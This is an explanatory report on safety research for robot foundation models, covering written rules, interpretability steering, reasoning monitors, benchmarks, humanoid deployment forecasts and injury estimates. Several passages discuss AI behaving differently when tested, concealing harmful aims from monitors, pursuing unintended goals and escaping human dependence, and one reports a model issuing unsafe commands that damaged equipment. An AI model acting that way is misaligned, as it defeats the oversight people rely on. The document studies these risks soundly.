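### Constitutions and other written rules

Generated constitutions improved language models' judgements in Google DeepMind's tests, but a robot also has to notice when a rule applies. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. Some risks appear only as the robot works. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is dirty. The benchmark checks the order of events, so wiping the plate after putting the apple on it counts as unsafe.

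The researchers first gave the models a general reminder to consider hazards. In a second condition, the models had to list the risks and plan around them before acting.

| Model | Tasks completed, general reminder | Completed safely | Tasks completed, listing risks first | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
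| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |

Lu and colleagues report that when models listed risks, the share of safety conditions met rose by 9.3% on average and task success fell by 9.4%. A plain average over the 16 models in their results gives a larger drop in task success, about 12 percentage points. Part of this drop does not matter, because some of the lost completions were unsafe. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks after listing risks, but exactly as many safely as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only slightly fewer tasks and became safer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lost some safe completions. Safety reasoning therefore reduces useful task completion for some models, but by less than the average drop in task success suggests.

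In a third condition, the researchers told the models the exact safety conditions for each scene. GPT-4o then met 91.2% of the conditions that became relevant and completed 67.5% of tasks safely. This suggests that the better models can follow a specific rule when given one, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing the risk. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks in which many agents perceived the hazard but failed to plan safely around it. A written rule could help those agents, but not ones that fail to notice the hazard at all.

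Nobody can specify the exact conditions for every kitchen in advance, so a constitution needs more general rules. Sharrock and colleagues saw the limits of one such rule on their wheeled robot. At first the model tried to drive the robot down stairs. After they told the model that the robot had wheels, it began avoiding stairs, but it often couldn't tell them from ramps. When it tried to warn people about some stairs by moving closer to take a picture, it drove the robot off the edge.

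Written rules may have even less influence on a VLA. In tests with a version of π0, Häon and colleagues found that adding a word such as "low" to the prompt changed the planned or executed movements less than altering the model's internal signals did. It is still unknown whether a longer set of rules, such as a constitution, would change how a VLA moves near people.

### Interpretability

Häon and colleagues altered those signals by picking out groups of vectors related to words such as "slow" or "low" and replacing their weights *fᵢ*(*x*) with a fixed number. In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced movements on average 28% larger than the "slow" groups. The researchers then trained the model on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, without labels for either, and ran it on a real robot arm. The "low" setting gave the lowest paths over ten runs, but the "high" setting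 looked much like no intervention.

The speed test on the same arm is weaker evidence because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements. The model did predict steered movements, and the "slow" ones were the slowest. The physical evidence for steering therefore comes from one task with a toy penguin and a basket.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a more precise method, with a formula borrowed from work on language models. They average the model's internal signals at one layer into a vector *x* and train a simple "observer" to read a quantity from it, such as how far the robot is about to move:

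*r* = *W*·*x* + *b*.

If the reading *r* is above a permitted maximum *m*, a controller adds

*u* = (*m* − *r*) *W* / ‖*W*‖²

to the signals. Putting *x* + *u* into the first equation gives a reading of exactly *m*, and *u* is the smallest change that does so. With π0.5, a successor to π0, the method improved compliance with the limits in simulation and on real hardware while preserving task performance. It added only about 1% to the computing time, so it is fast enough to run as the robot moves.

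This is the best evidence so far that an interpretability method can move from language models to a working robot. But the calculation guarantees only the observer's reading, so if the observer is wrong about the robot, the correction will be wrong too. Averaging may also discard important information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs by Grant and colleagues, in which averaging across the input destroyed information that the models needed to act. Buurmeijer and colleagues still got useful readings, but the finding is a reason to test their observers on more tasks.

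Both groups chose in advance which features to look for. Swann and colleagues (2026) instead trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's signals into simpler parts, to discover features in π0.5. According to Buurmeijer and colleagues, Swann's group then checked the features by strengthening or removing them. Sparse autoencoders could reveal a concept no one thought to look for, although people must still work out what each feature means.

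Even a correct reading of a model's internal state may not predict what the robot will do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that researchers could recover the link between words and objects from inside the models it studied with over 99% accuracy. The failure arose later, in the part of the network that produces actions. A monitor that confirmed the model had recognised a child would miss this kind of failure.

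These methods have best controlled features such as height and speed, which an ordinary motor controller can limit more reliably. Interpretability would add more if it could detect that a robot was about to hand over a knife or was pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Researchers are actively studying how to audit language models for hidden goals, but the steering experiments on VLAs have not tested such audits.

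### Monitoring written reasoning

A planner that reasons in words leaves a record that people or another model can read. Sharrock and colleagues read the reasoning of every model they tested and used it to sort failures into problems with tools, maps, social understanding, images and fine movement. In an earlier trial, the charging dock malfunctioned and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of increasingly deranged text, including mock reviews of a musical about docking. Someone watching the robot would have seen only that it was failing to dock, but a monitor reading the text would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models.

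Monitoring works less well when the reasoning is sensible and the mistake lies elsewhere. The written plan to photograph the stairs and warn people would have passed almost any check. Yin and colleagues also placed a GPT-4 filter between the planner and the simulated robot to check each step and stop the plan if the step looked unsafe. The filter blocked some hazardous orders but also many safe ones, and it gave virtually no benefit on longer tasks. In one such task, the robot must turn off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. Turning the burner on is normal, and the danger comes from failing to turn it off, so a filter would have to follow the whole task to catch the mistake.

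A VLA such as π0 produces no written reasoning to monitor between the subtask and the movement. An observer like the one Buurmeijer and colleagues built could partly fill this gap, but it reads only the quantities it was trained to read. It is also unclear whether a planner's text would reveal a harmful aim that the model was trying to conceal while controlling a robot, because none of these experiments tested for one.

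### Evaluation

Developers can give a robot's planner the same kinds of written tests as a chatbot, but these tests have the same limits as the ASIMOV benchmarks. Sharrock and colleagues instead ran six models through six delivery tasks, five times each, on their wheeled robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40%, while three people steering the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. None of the models noticed that the person waiting for the butter had left their desk. In another task, Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later, without waiting for anyone to take the butter.

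Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robots, completed only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not help, but the difference between 8 and 12 successes out of 30 could easily be chance. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The experiment still revealed problems, such as the robot driving off the stairs, that no written test would have produced.

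Simulators allow many more trials but do not model everything. The one Yin and colleagues used could not represent an object as wet, so it could not register a robot pouring water over something. They also had GPT-4 judge the written plans, and its verdicts matched people's about 90% of the time. In the *IS-Bench* simulation, only the robot can change anything, so a toddler, for example, cannot walk in. Alt and colleagues predict that advanced robot models will also learn to recognise simulated scenes as tests and behave differently in them. They base this on language models, some of which can already tell when they are being tested.

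Of the experiments above, those by Sharrock, Häon and Buurmeijer and their colleagues used real robots. They measured deliveries, the height of a robot arm and compliance with set limits, but not how often a robot avoided hurting someone. A buyer would most want to know that rate, but researchers can't ethically put people in danger to measure it.

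## Robot deployment forecasts and when the risk becomes pressing

A badly behaved robot model can do little harm while it runs only in laboratories. The total harm depends on how many robots work near people and for how long, and forecasters disagree widely about when those numbers will become large. Most of the figures cover humanoids, an imperfect stand-in for robots controlled by foundation models, because a humanoid may only be following a scripted dance and a vision-language-action model (VLA) can also control an arm on a table. Chinese factories made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026), roughly 20 times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide.

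### Robots shipped and robots at work

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000, by the research firm Omdia (cited in TechNode, 2026), to more than 18,000, in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Shipments have grown quickly since then, and Counterpoint, another research firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

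The counts for the first half of 2026 also differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's counts, Counterpoint Research (2026) reports its own, and *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) reports those of Smart Analytics Global.

| Research firm | All humanoids, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
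| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |

A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Definitions probably explain some of the difference between estimates, since "humanoid" can include small robots and robots on wheels. A robot's size also affects the injuries it can cause. CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids IDC credits to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size.

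Most of these robots do little ordinary work. IDC found that about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres. Counterpoint's breakdown is similar, with over 60% for entertainment, research and data collection, about 19% for guiding and other services, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global instead puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Smart Analytics Global's commercial category may include robots that companies hire for shows.

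Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are actually working. Most of the others went to entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

Entertainment robots may need less judgement than robots that help in kitchens, but they can still hurt spectators, and they are around far more children than warehouse robots are. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public places, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese theme-park group by the end of the year.

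None of these breakdowns separates autonomous robots from robots that a person controls. 1X's NEO still needs remote operators for anything beyond basic chores, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. In an early press trial, a person controlled every movement, and the robot still nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Hours of operation under human control are weak evidence of how safe the robot's own model is.

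### Company targets and deliveries

In January 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected to make at least several thousand. Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). IDC classed Optimus as still in internal testing, according to IT Brief Australia. Counterpoint's estimate was the highest, at nearly 5% of 16,000 installations, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), which is just under 800 robots and less than a tenth of the plan.

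Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026, but gave neither a unit count nor a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Musk now wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports. At that rate, Tesla would match worldwide humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 in about nine days.

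Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 of Tesla's first Optimus robots to practise tasks and generate training data rather than go to customers. Tesla now expects to start supplying other companies at the end of 2027, about a year later than it had planned to place robots outside its own factories. Tesla's employees would therefore face the risks of a rapid expansion before the public did.

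| Company | Target or order | Delivered or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 10,000 in 2025; 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Fewer than 800 in 2025 on any of the three estimates; 2026 output undisclosed |
| Figure | 100,000 over four years, announced in January 2025 | Tens in 2025 (IDC), or a few hundred at most (Omdia) |
| 1X | Capacity for 10,000 a year, rising to over 100,000 by the end of 2027 | First factory units went to research and internal home testing |
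| Agility | An order for 1,000 from one related party, shipping in 2027 | Three robots at its flagship customer; no robot sales in the first half of 2026 |
| UBTECH | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026, raised from 2,000–3,000 | About 1,000 humanoids of all types in the first half |

The figures for 1X come from 1X (2026), which also said it had sold its first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. Agility reported revenue of just $174,362 for the first half of 2026. The American companies' targets are therefore poor predictors of when their robots will arrive. Chinese makers have delivered far more, but Chinese regulators are examining whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

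### Forecasts to 2030 and beyond

Analysts have repeatedly raised their forecasts of humanoid robot shipments. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. Counterpoint says the industry passed that number in the first nine months of 2026. IDC raised its 2030 forecast by almost half between April and September 2026, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The later Omdia forecast below comes from Gizmochina (2026), and the Morgan Stanley forecast comes from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

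| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Humanoids | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | July 2024 | 38,000 in 2030 | World shipments |
| Omdia | January 2026 | Nearly 2.6 million in 2035 | World shipments |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 in 2030 | World shipments |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 in 2030 | Sales to outside customers in China |
| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | World shipments |
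| IDC | September 2026 | Over 750,000 in 2030 | World shipments |

Forecasts of robots doing useful work have been less accurate. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, and in December Counterpoint still described such uses as proof of concept.

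These forecasters also have commercial interests. Research firms sell reports to the industry, and investment banks earn fees from share sales and trading. In October 2026, JPMorgan upgraded Unitree's shares and raised its forecast of the company's 2028 humanoid sales from 41,000 to 111,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. It also raised Unitree's expected market share from 8% to 21%. The old and new figures both imply a world market of about half a million robots, so the bank had become more optimistic mainly about Unitree. Some financial figures estimate the potential market rather than the number of robots, such as RBC Capital Markets' $9 trillion for 2050, reported in Ngo (2026), *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*.

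Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, is a prominent sceptic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that companies are training robots mainly on images and movement, while human hands depend on a rich sense of touch. He expects that in 15 years many robots sold as humanoids will have wheels and specialised designs. Brooks also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. His argument is about what robots can do with their hands, so large shipments to theme parks do not refute it.

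Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar take nearly the opposite view in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect advanced AI first to direct human workers and later to run factories in which robots build more robots. They estimate that such an economy might initially double its number of robots about once a year, then grow faster. IDC's 2030 forecast implies that annual shipments will more than double each year from 2025, although from a tiny base. But if shipments reached a million in 2031 and then followed Omdia's forecast to 2035, they would grow by only about 27% a year, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate once it no longer depends on human labour.

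General AI forecasts are less useful for predicting robot deployment. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a "general AI" to be able to assemble a model car, but one successful system would meet that condition. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts mostly about AI in general, and a predicted date for human-level office work doesn't indicate how many robots will be in homes.

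### Dexterity, reliability, price and factory capacity

Much of the disagreement is about hands. Musk calls them the hardest part of Optimus. NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points out that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to do everyday chores. If Brooks is right about touch, more training video and more factories will not solve the problem with hands.

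Reliability determines whether a capable robot saves any labour. Suppose a robot handles 480 objects in a shift. With a 99% success rate, it would fail about five times, and someone would have to stay nearby. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every two shifts, and one person could look after many robots. Parts also wear out, and iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) reports that Tesla is still working on Optimus's durability.

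Price is already less of an obstacle. The average robot price reported by IDC fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, though a shift towards smaller models may explain part of the drop. A $30,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for three years would cost $5 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. That would be cheap in many countries if the robot worked as fast as a person, but needing constant help would make it expensive.

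Factory capacity limits how quickly robots can spread once customers want them. Tesla has described Optimus as its hardest product to scale because no supply chain existed for humanoids. Production of small consumer robots can grow faster. PrimeBOT, whose robots start at about $3,000, went from 5,000 to 10,000 units in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. But robots must also be able to do useful work, so dexterity and reliability are better signs than production capacity of whether the larger forecasts will come true.

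### When routine injuries become common

The risk could become pressing at three points: when routine injuries become common, when one faulty update can hurt many people at once, and when robots can sustain large projects without people. These points depend on different conditions, so they could arrive years apart.

For routine injuries, the expected number each year is

robots × hours per robot × serious injuries per hour.

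Suppose that 1 million robots each work 2,000 hours a year, about as long as a full-time employee, and cause one serious injury per 10 million hours. The result is

1,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 200 serious injuries a year.

All the inputs in the table below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the injury rate for such robots.

| Change from the example | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|
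| None | 200 |
| 100,000 robots | 20 |
| 10 million robots | 2,000 |
| 300 hours a year, for a household robot used for short chores | 30 |
| 6,000 hours a year, for a robot that works most of the day and night | 600 |
| One injury per million hours | 2,000 |
| One injury per 100 million hours | 20 |

Only the hours robots work near people should count toward their injury rate. If 3,000 humanoids now work full time near people, which fits Zhou's rough estimate, a rate of one serious injury per 10 million hours would produce 0.6 serious injuries a year. A year without one would therefore be weak evidence that the robots are safer than that. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, showing that the rate was no higher than one per 10 million would take 30 million hours without a serious injury, or five years for a fleet of 3,000.

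If the number of robots doubles each year, the injury rate per robot has to halve each year to keep total injuries constant.

If annual humanoid shipments grew steadily from an assumed 55,000 in 2026 to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, makers would ship their millionth humanoid during 2030. If only a third of the robots worked near people, the number doing so would probably reach a million around 2032, or later if many wore out. Tesla could build a million by the end of 2028 if it met its target, but its record makes that unlikely.

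### When one update can hurt many people

The harm a shared fault can do depends on how many robots run the same software and update together, so worldwide shipments are a poor measure of the risk. The hypothetical fleet that stopped recognising kneeling people had 100,000 robots. At the same risk per robot, a fleet of 10,000 would still cause about 100 deaths.

Some makers have already built at least 10,000 robots each. AgiBot had produced 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though these include several models, which may not share software. PrimeBOT has built a roughly similar number. A robot's weight and strength also affect whether a fault could seriously injure people. NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, so it should do less damage in a fall than Figure's 60 kg robot.

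1X could have 100,000 robots in homes around 2028 if it comes close to its production target. One faulty update could then hurt many people while routine injuries were still rare. This risk would come later if 1X updated its robots in small groups or kept them too weak to cause severe injuries.

### When robots can work without people

An AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend would currently need people to do most of its physical work. Robots would remove the protection this dependence provides if they could, for example, run a data centre and its power supply and also repair and replace themselves.

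A robot workforce can replace itself only if each robot, over its working life, does more work than it takes to make and maintain another. Suppose a robot lasts 10,000 working hours and works at half a person's speed, so it does the equivalent of 5,000 hours of human work. If it sells at a profit for $30,000 and labour throughout the supply chain costs an average of $10 an hour, making it takes at most 3,000 hours of human work. That would leave at least 2,000 hours for maintenance and other projects.

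On these invented figures, the number of hours may not be the main obstacle. The robots would also need the skills to mine and refine metals, make computer chips and repair power lines, and enough machines to do all of this at once. Shipment counts would not show when they had reached that point. A more useful measure would be how long robots can keep a factory and themselves running without human help.

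This is the hardest of the three dates to estimate. It could come soon after the kind of AI that Davidson and Hadshar describe, but would probably be well after 2040 if dexterity advances as slowly as Brooks expects. It would also come later if advanced AI did not solve robotics first.

### How early the work has to start

Safety standards take years to develop. ISO revised its industrial robot standard in 2025, 14 years after the previous edition. The standard's force limits for robots that work beside people first appeared in a separate document in 2016 and were added to the main standard nine years later. The European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in 2021, and it applies from 2027. The UN set up its working group on automated vehicles in 2018 and adopted global rules for driverless systems eight years later.

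China has moved faster. Its industry ministry issued guidance on humanoid robots in November 2023, and 24 Chasa reports that the first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. This speed helps only if the standards cover the right hazards. Rules about batteries or joints could be ready long before anyone knows how to test a model's decisions.

Research also takes time. Five years passed between the 2017 backflip experiment and ChatGPT, which brought the same basic method to a mass audience. Robot safety research could take longer because experiments require hardware, or less time if researchers can adapt existing methods.

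Research and standards development can overlap, but a standard can only require tests that already exist. Five to ten years is therefore a reasonable but rough range for the whole process. The table applies this range to the date when a million robots might be working near people.

| Forecast | A million robots near people | Latest start, five years' work | Latest start, ten years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
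| Tesla meets its target and sells widely | 2029 | 2024 | 2019 |
| IDC's path, with a third of robots near people | 2032 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Slow progress, in line with Brooks | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |

The scenario in the Tesla row is the least likely, but the one in the middle row already leaves almost no spare time, and a dangerous shared fault could come several years earlier. If deployment is slow, standards written now might suit robots that nobody ends up selling, which is a reason to begin with test methods and injury data that would apply to many designs. Companies can take simpler precautions before either is ready. For example, a maker with 100,000 robots can send an update to 100 of them and watch those for a week before updating the rest.

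## Hardware, simulation and data as obstacles to research

Safety research on robots requires a robot to test, a place to run it, people to reset the scene after each trial, and a way to learn how robots fail outside the laboratory. In 2026 the robot itself is often the cheapest of these four.

### What a robot laboratory costs

The SO-101, a desktop arm that Hugging Face developed with RobotStudio, costs about $122 in parts. A second "leader" arm, which a person moves by hand to steer the first, brings the total to about $230, according to the retailer's page *SO-101 Robot Arm*. The arm lifts about 500 g, so it can lift a cup but not a full kettle. XLeRobot, a project that builds a household robot from these arms, sells a kit for $579 without the battery and cart.

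Research groups usually want two sturdier arms. Another retailer's page, *OpenArm vs SO-100* (2026), prices the OpenArm at $2,800 to $3,500 and warns that the cheapest arms limit the quality of the data a researcher can collect. Small humanoids cost about as much. The parts for the two-legged robot in Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) cost around $2,500, and Unitree's R1 sells for $4,900.

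The table combines these robot prices with assumed figures for all other costs. The last row gives the cost of the same researchers and computing for work on language models.

| | Student, one project | University group, one year | Dedicated institute, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | One SO-101 pair, $230 | Two OpenArms, $7,000 | Ten pairs of OpenArms and four R1s, $90,000 |
| Cameras, controls and spare parts | $200 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
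| Computing | $300 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Laboratory space | None | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Researchers | Unpaid | $170,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Robot operators and technicians | None | $30,000 | $350,000 |
| Total | $730 | $255,000 | $3.57 million |
| Language models instead | $300 | $200,000 | $2.75 million |

On these assumptions, robots make a university group or an institute about 30% more expensive, though the machines account for less than 3% of the budget. The student pays more than twice as much, but the extra $430 is about the price of a phone. A group that needs stronger or more precise arms would pay much more. The budgets differ more in how much research they produce, because a robot trial takes minutes of someone's time, while a chatbot answers in seconds.

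### Friction, contact and people

Simulation avoids most of that labour, and simulated crashes damage no equipment. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,100 simulated trials in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly chose the movements of two robot arms. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of them, a higher average than any of 40 public robot models had achieved on the same benchmark, although it also received written descriptions of the tasks. The researchers halted tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt, but the behaviour that ended the tests was what a safety researcher would have wanted to measure.

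The sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world, is often widest where the robot touches something. Suppose a gripper holds a 500 g mug between two fingers, each pressing with a force *N*. Friction can support a weight of up to 2*μN*, where *μ* describes how well the surfaces grip each other. The mug weighs 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 6 newtons and the simulator sets *μ* at 0.5, the grip can support

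2 × 0.5 × 6 = 6 newtons,

and the mug stays up. If the real mug is wet and *μ* is 0.3, the same grip supports only 3.6 newtons and the mug falls.

Contact forces are just as sensitive to small errors. If pressing 1 mm further into a surface adds 10 newtons, a simulation that places a table 3 mm too low will underestimate the force on it by 30 newtons.

Developers can randomly vary friction, weight and lighting during training so that the robot learns to cope with variation. This works less well for people, because nobody knows the full range of what they might do. A programmer can make a simulated toddler cross a room, but a real one may turn round, grab the robot's arm or sit on its foot. Adults also change their behaviour as they come to trust a machine. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists human responses among the things that ordinary simulation misses, along with rare physical events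 and the behaviour of motors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that most safety evaluations of VLAs nevertheless take place in simulation.

### Predicting success and predicting harm

Some researchers now replace hand-built simulators with a world model, a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record if the robot made a given movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) checked one such model against more than 1,600 real trials.

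The team retrained Google's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings. The robot's control model took the generated images as input and output its next movements, and Veo 2 then generated the result. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. For comparison, a real two-armed robot did five tabletop tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

The world model ranked eight versions of the robot model accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds. The world model correctly predicted that the best version's success would fall most when the object to pick up was unfamiliar. Across the kinds of change, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86, based on very few data points. The world model still simulated contact with small objects poorly, and in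 one video an object appeared from nowhere. *RoboWorld* (2026) also found that the errors of another world model occurred mainly when the robot handled objects.

The Gemini Robotics Team looked for safety violations by using a world model to generate scenes that contained a hazard. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot model moved its gripper into a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The team saw the same behaviour when it rebuilt the scenes with real props, but it published neither predicted nor real violation rates. The examples therefore show that a world model can reveal dangers, but not how many it misses.

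Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, did compare the rates, using a physics simulator. They wrote safety requirements as formal rules that a program checks at every step. With G for "always" and W for "unless and until", a rule for pouring might be

G(¬spill) ∧ (¬tilt W over_bowl),

which means that the robot never spills anything and does not tilt the jug before it is over the bowl. The researchers ran 12 matched conditions in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 trials of each. Simulated and real task success had a correlation of 0.91. For safety violations, the correlation was 0.09, which is close to none.

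Although twelve conditions are a small sample, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two correlations, whose 95% ranges are roughly 0.70 to 0.97 for success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations. Noise may explain part of it, because with 30 trials a measured violation rate of 20% can easily be wrong by 14 percentage points. Errors that large would hide any agreement if the true rates were similar across conditions. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it does not support using simulated violation rates to predict real ones. Success rates are a poor substitute, since the robot broke a safety rule in 6–21% of the successful simulated trials.

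World models also tend to underestimate how much a small change in a scene can reduce a robot's success. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator to find small changes that sharply reduced a robot model's success rate, then tested whether seven world models reproduced each drop. The world models understated the drop in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven world models predicted an improvement. These errors were measured against the simulator, so they would come on top of the simulator's own differences from the real world. On two tasks with a real G1 humanoid, the world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were wrong by 9 to 24 percentage points on average.

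Results look much better in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.983 between the success predicted by a world model and real success for six robot models, each tested in 90 sessions. However, the world model received each robot's sequence of movements in advance, so it had to predict only their outcome and not how the robot would respond to generated images. The test also did not measure safety.

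### How many trials an answer takes

Researchers therefore still need real trials, and the number depends on the question. By the 3/*n* rule, bounding a failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. At five minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, that is

3,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 250 robot-hours,

or about six working weeks for one robot. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,740 trials. A chatbot could answer 3,000 prompts in an afternoon, for $30 at an assumed price of one cent each.

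Comparing two robot models requires a different calculation. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

trials of each model, or about 72 robot-hours for the pair. Rare harms take far longer. Detecting that a safeguard halves a violation rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 trials with the safeguard and as many without it, nearly 800 robot-hours in total.

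Published experiments tend to be much smaller. *SafeLoop* (2026) used two robot arms and one camera to test a safeguard that moves a robot back to an earlier position when danger develops. The safeguard reduced hazards by about 78% across three real tasks, with 25 trials per task. A test of this size can detect a large improvement when hazards are common. But even if a robot completed all 25 trials of a task without a hazard, its true hazard rate could still plausibly be 11%.

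Simulated trials can replace some real ones if their results agree closely. In the best case, unlimited simulation reduces the number of real trials needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same trial. The correlations from *ManiGuard* are across conditions, not single trials. If they also held for single trials, unlimited simulation would, in the best case, replace about 83% of the real trials needed to measure success and less than 1% of those needed to measure violations.

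### Open models and missing failures

Outside researchers can download several capable robot models, but usually not the newest ones.

| Resource | What outsiders can use | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | The model, its code and its training data | Little of importance |
| π series | π0 and π0.5 | Most of Physical Intelligence's own recordings; its best models, except through an API with a waitlist |
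| GR00T N1 | The model and part of its training data | The rest of the data |
| Gemini Robotics VLAs | Access for selected partners | The models' internals and training data |
| Figure's Helix | Published descriptions | The model and its data |
| Open X-Embodiment | More than a million recordings of 22 types of robot, pooled by many laboratories | – |
| DROID | About 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, with one type of arm | – |

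Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals to study or steer its signals, but an API allows only tests of behaviour. Open models also let outsiders try safety training. Peng and colleagues released 8,000 demonstrations that obey their rules and used them to retrain π0.5. Among trials in which the robot touched a relevant object, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. Adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate the remaining violations.

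Public robot recordings mostly contain successes, because developers collect them to teach robots how to do tasks. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that failures are sparse, filtered out or absent in robot datasets. It suggests that this is why world models often predict success even when the commanded movement should fail, for example when the gripper lets go too early. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same fault in existing world models, which depicted tasks as completed after failed grasps. Training on deliberately altered movements reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

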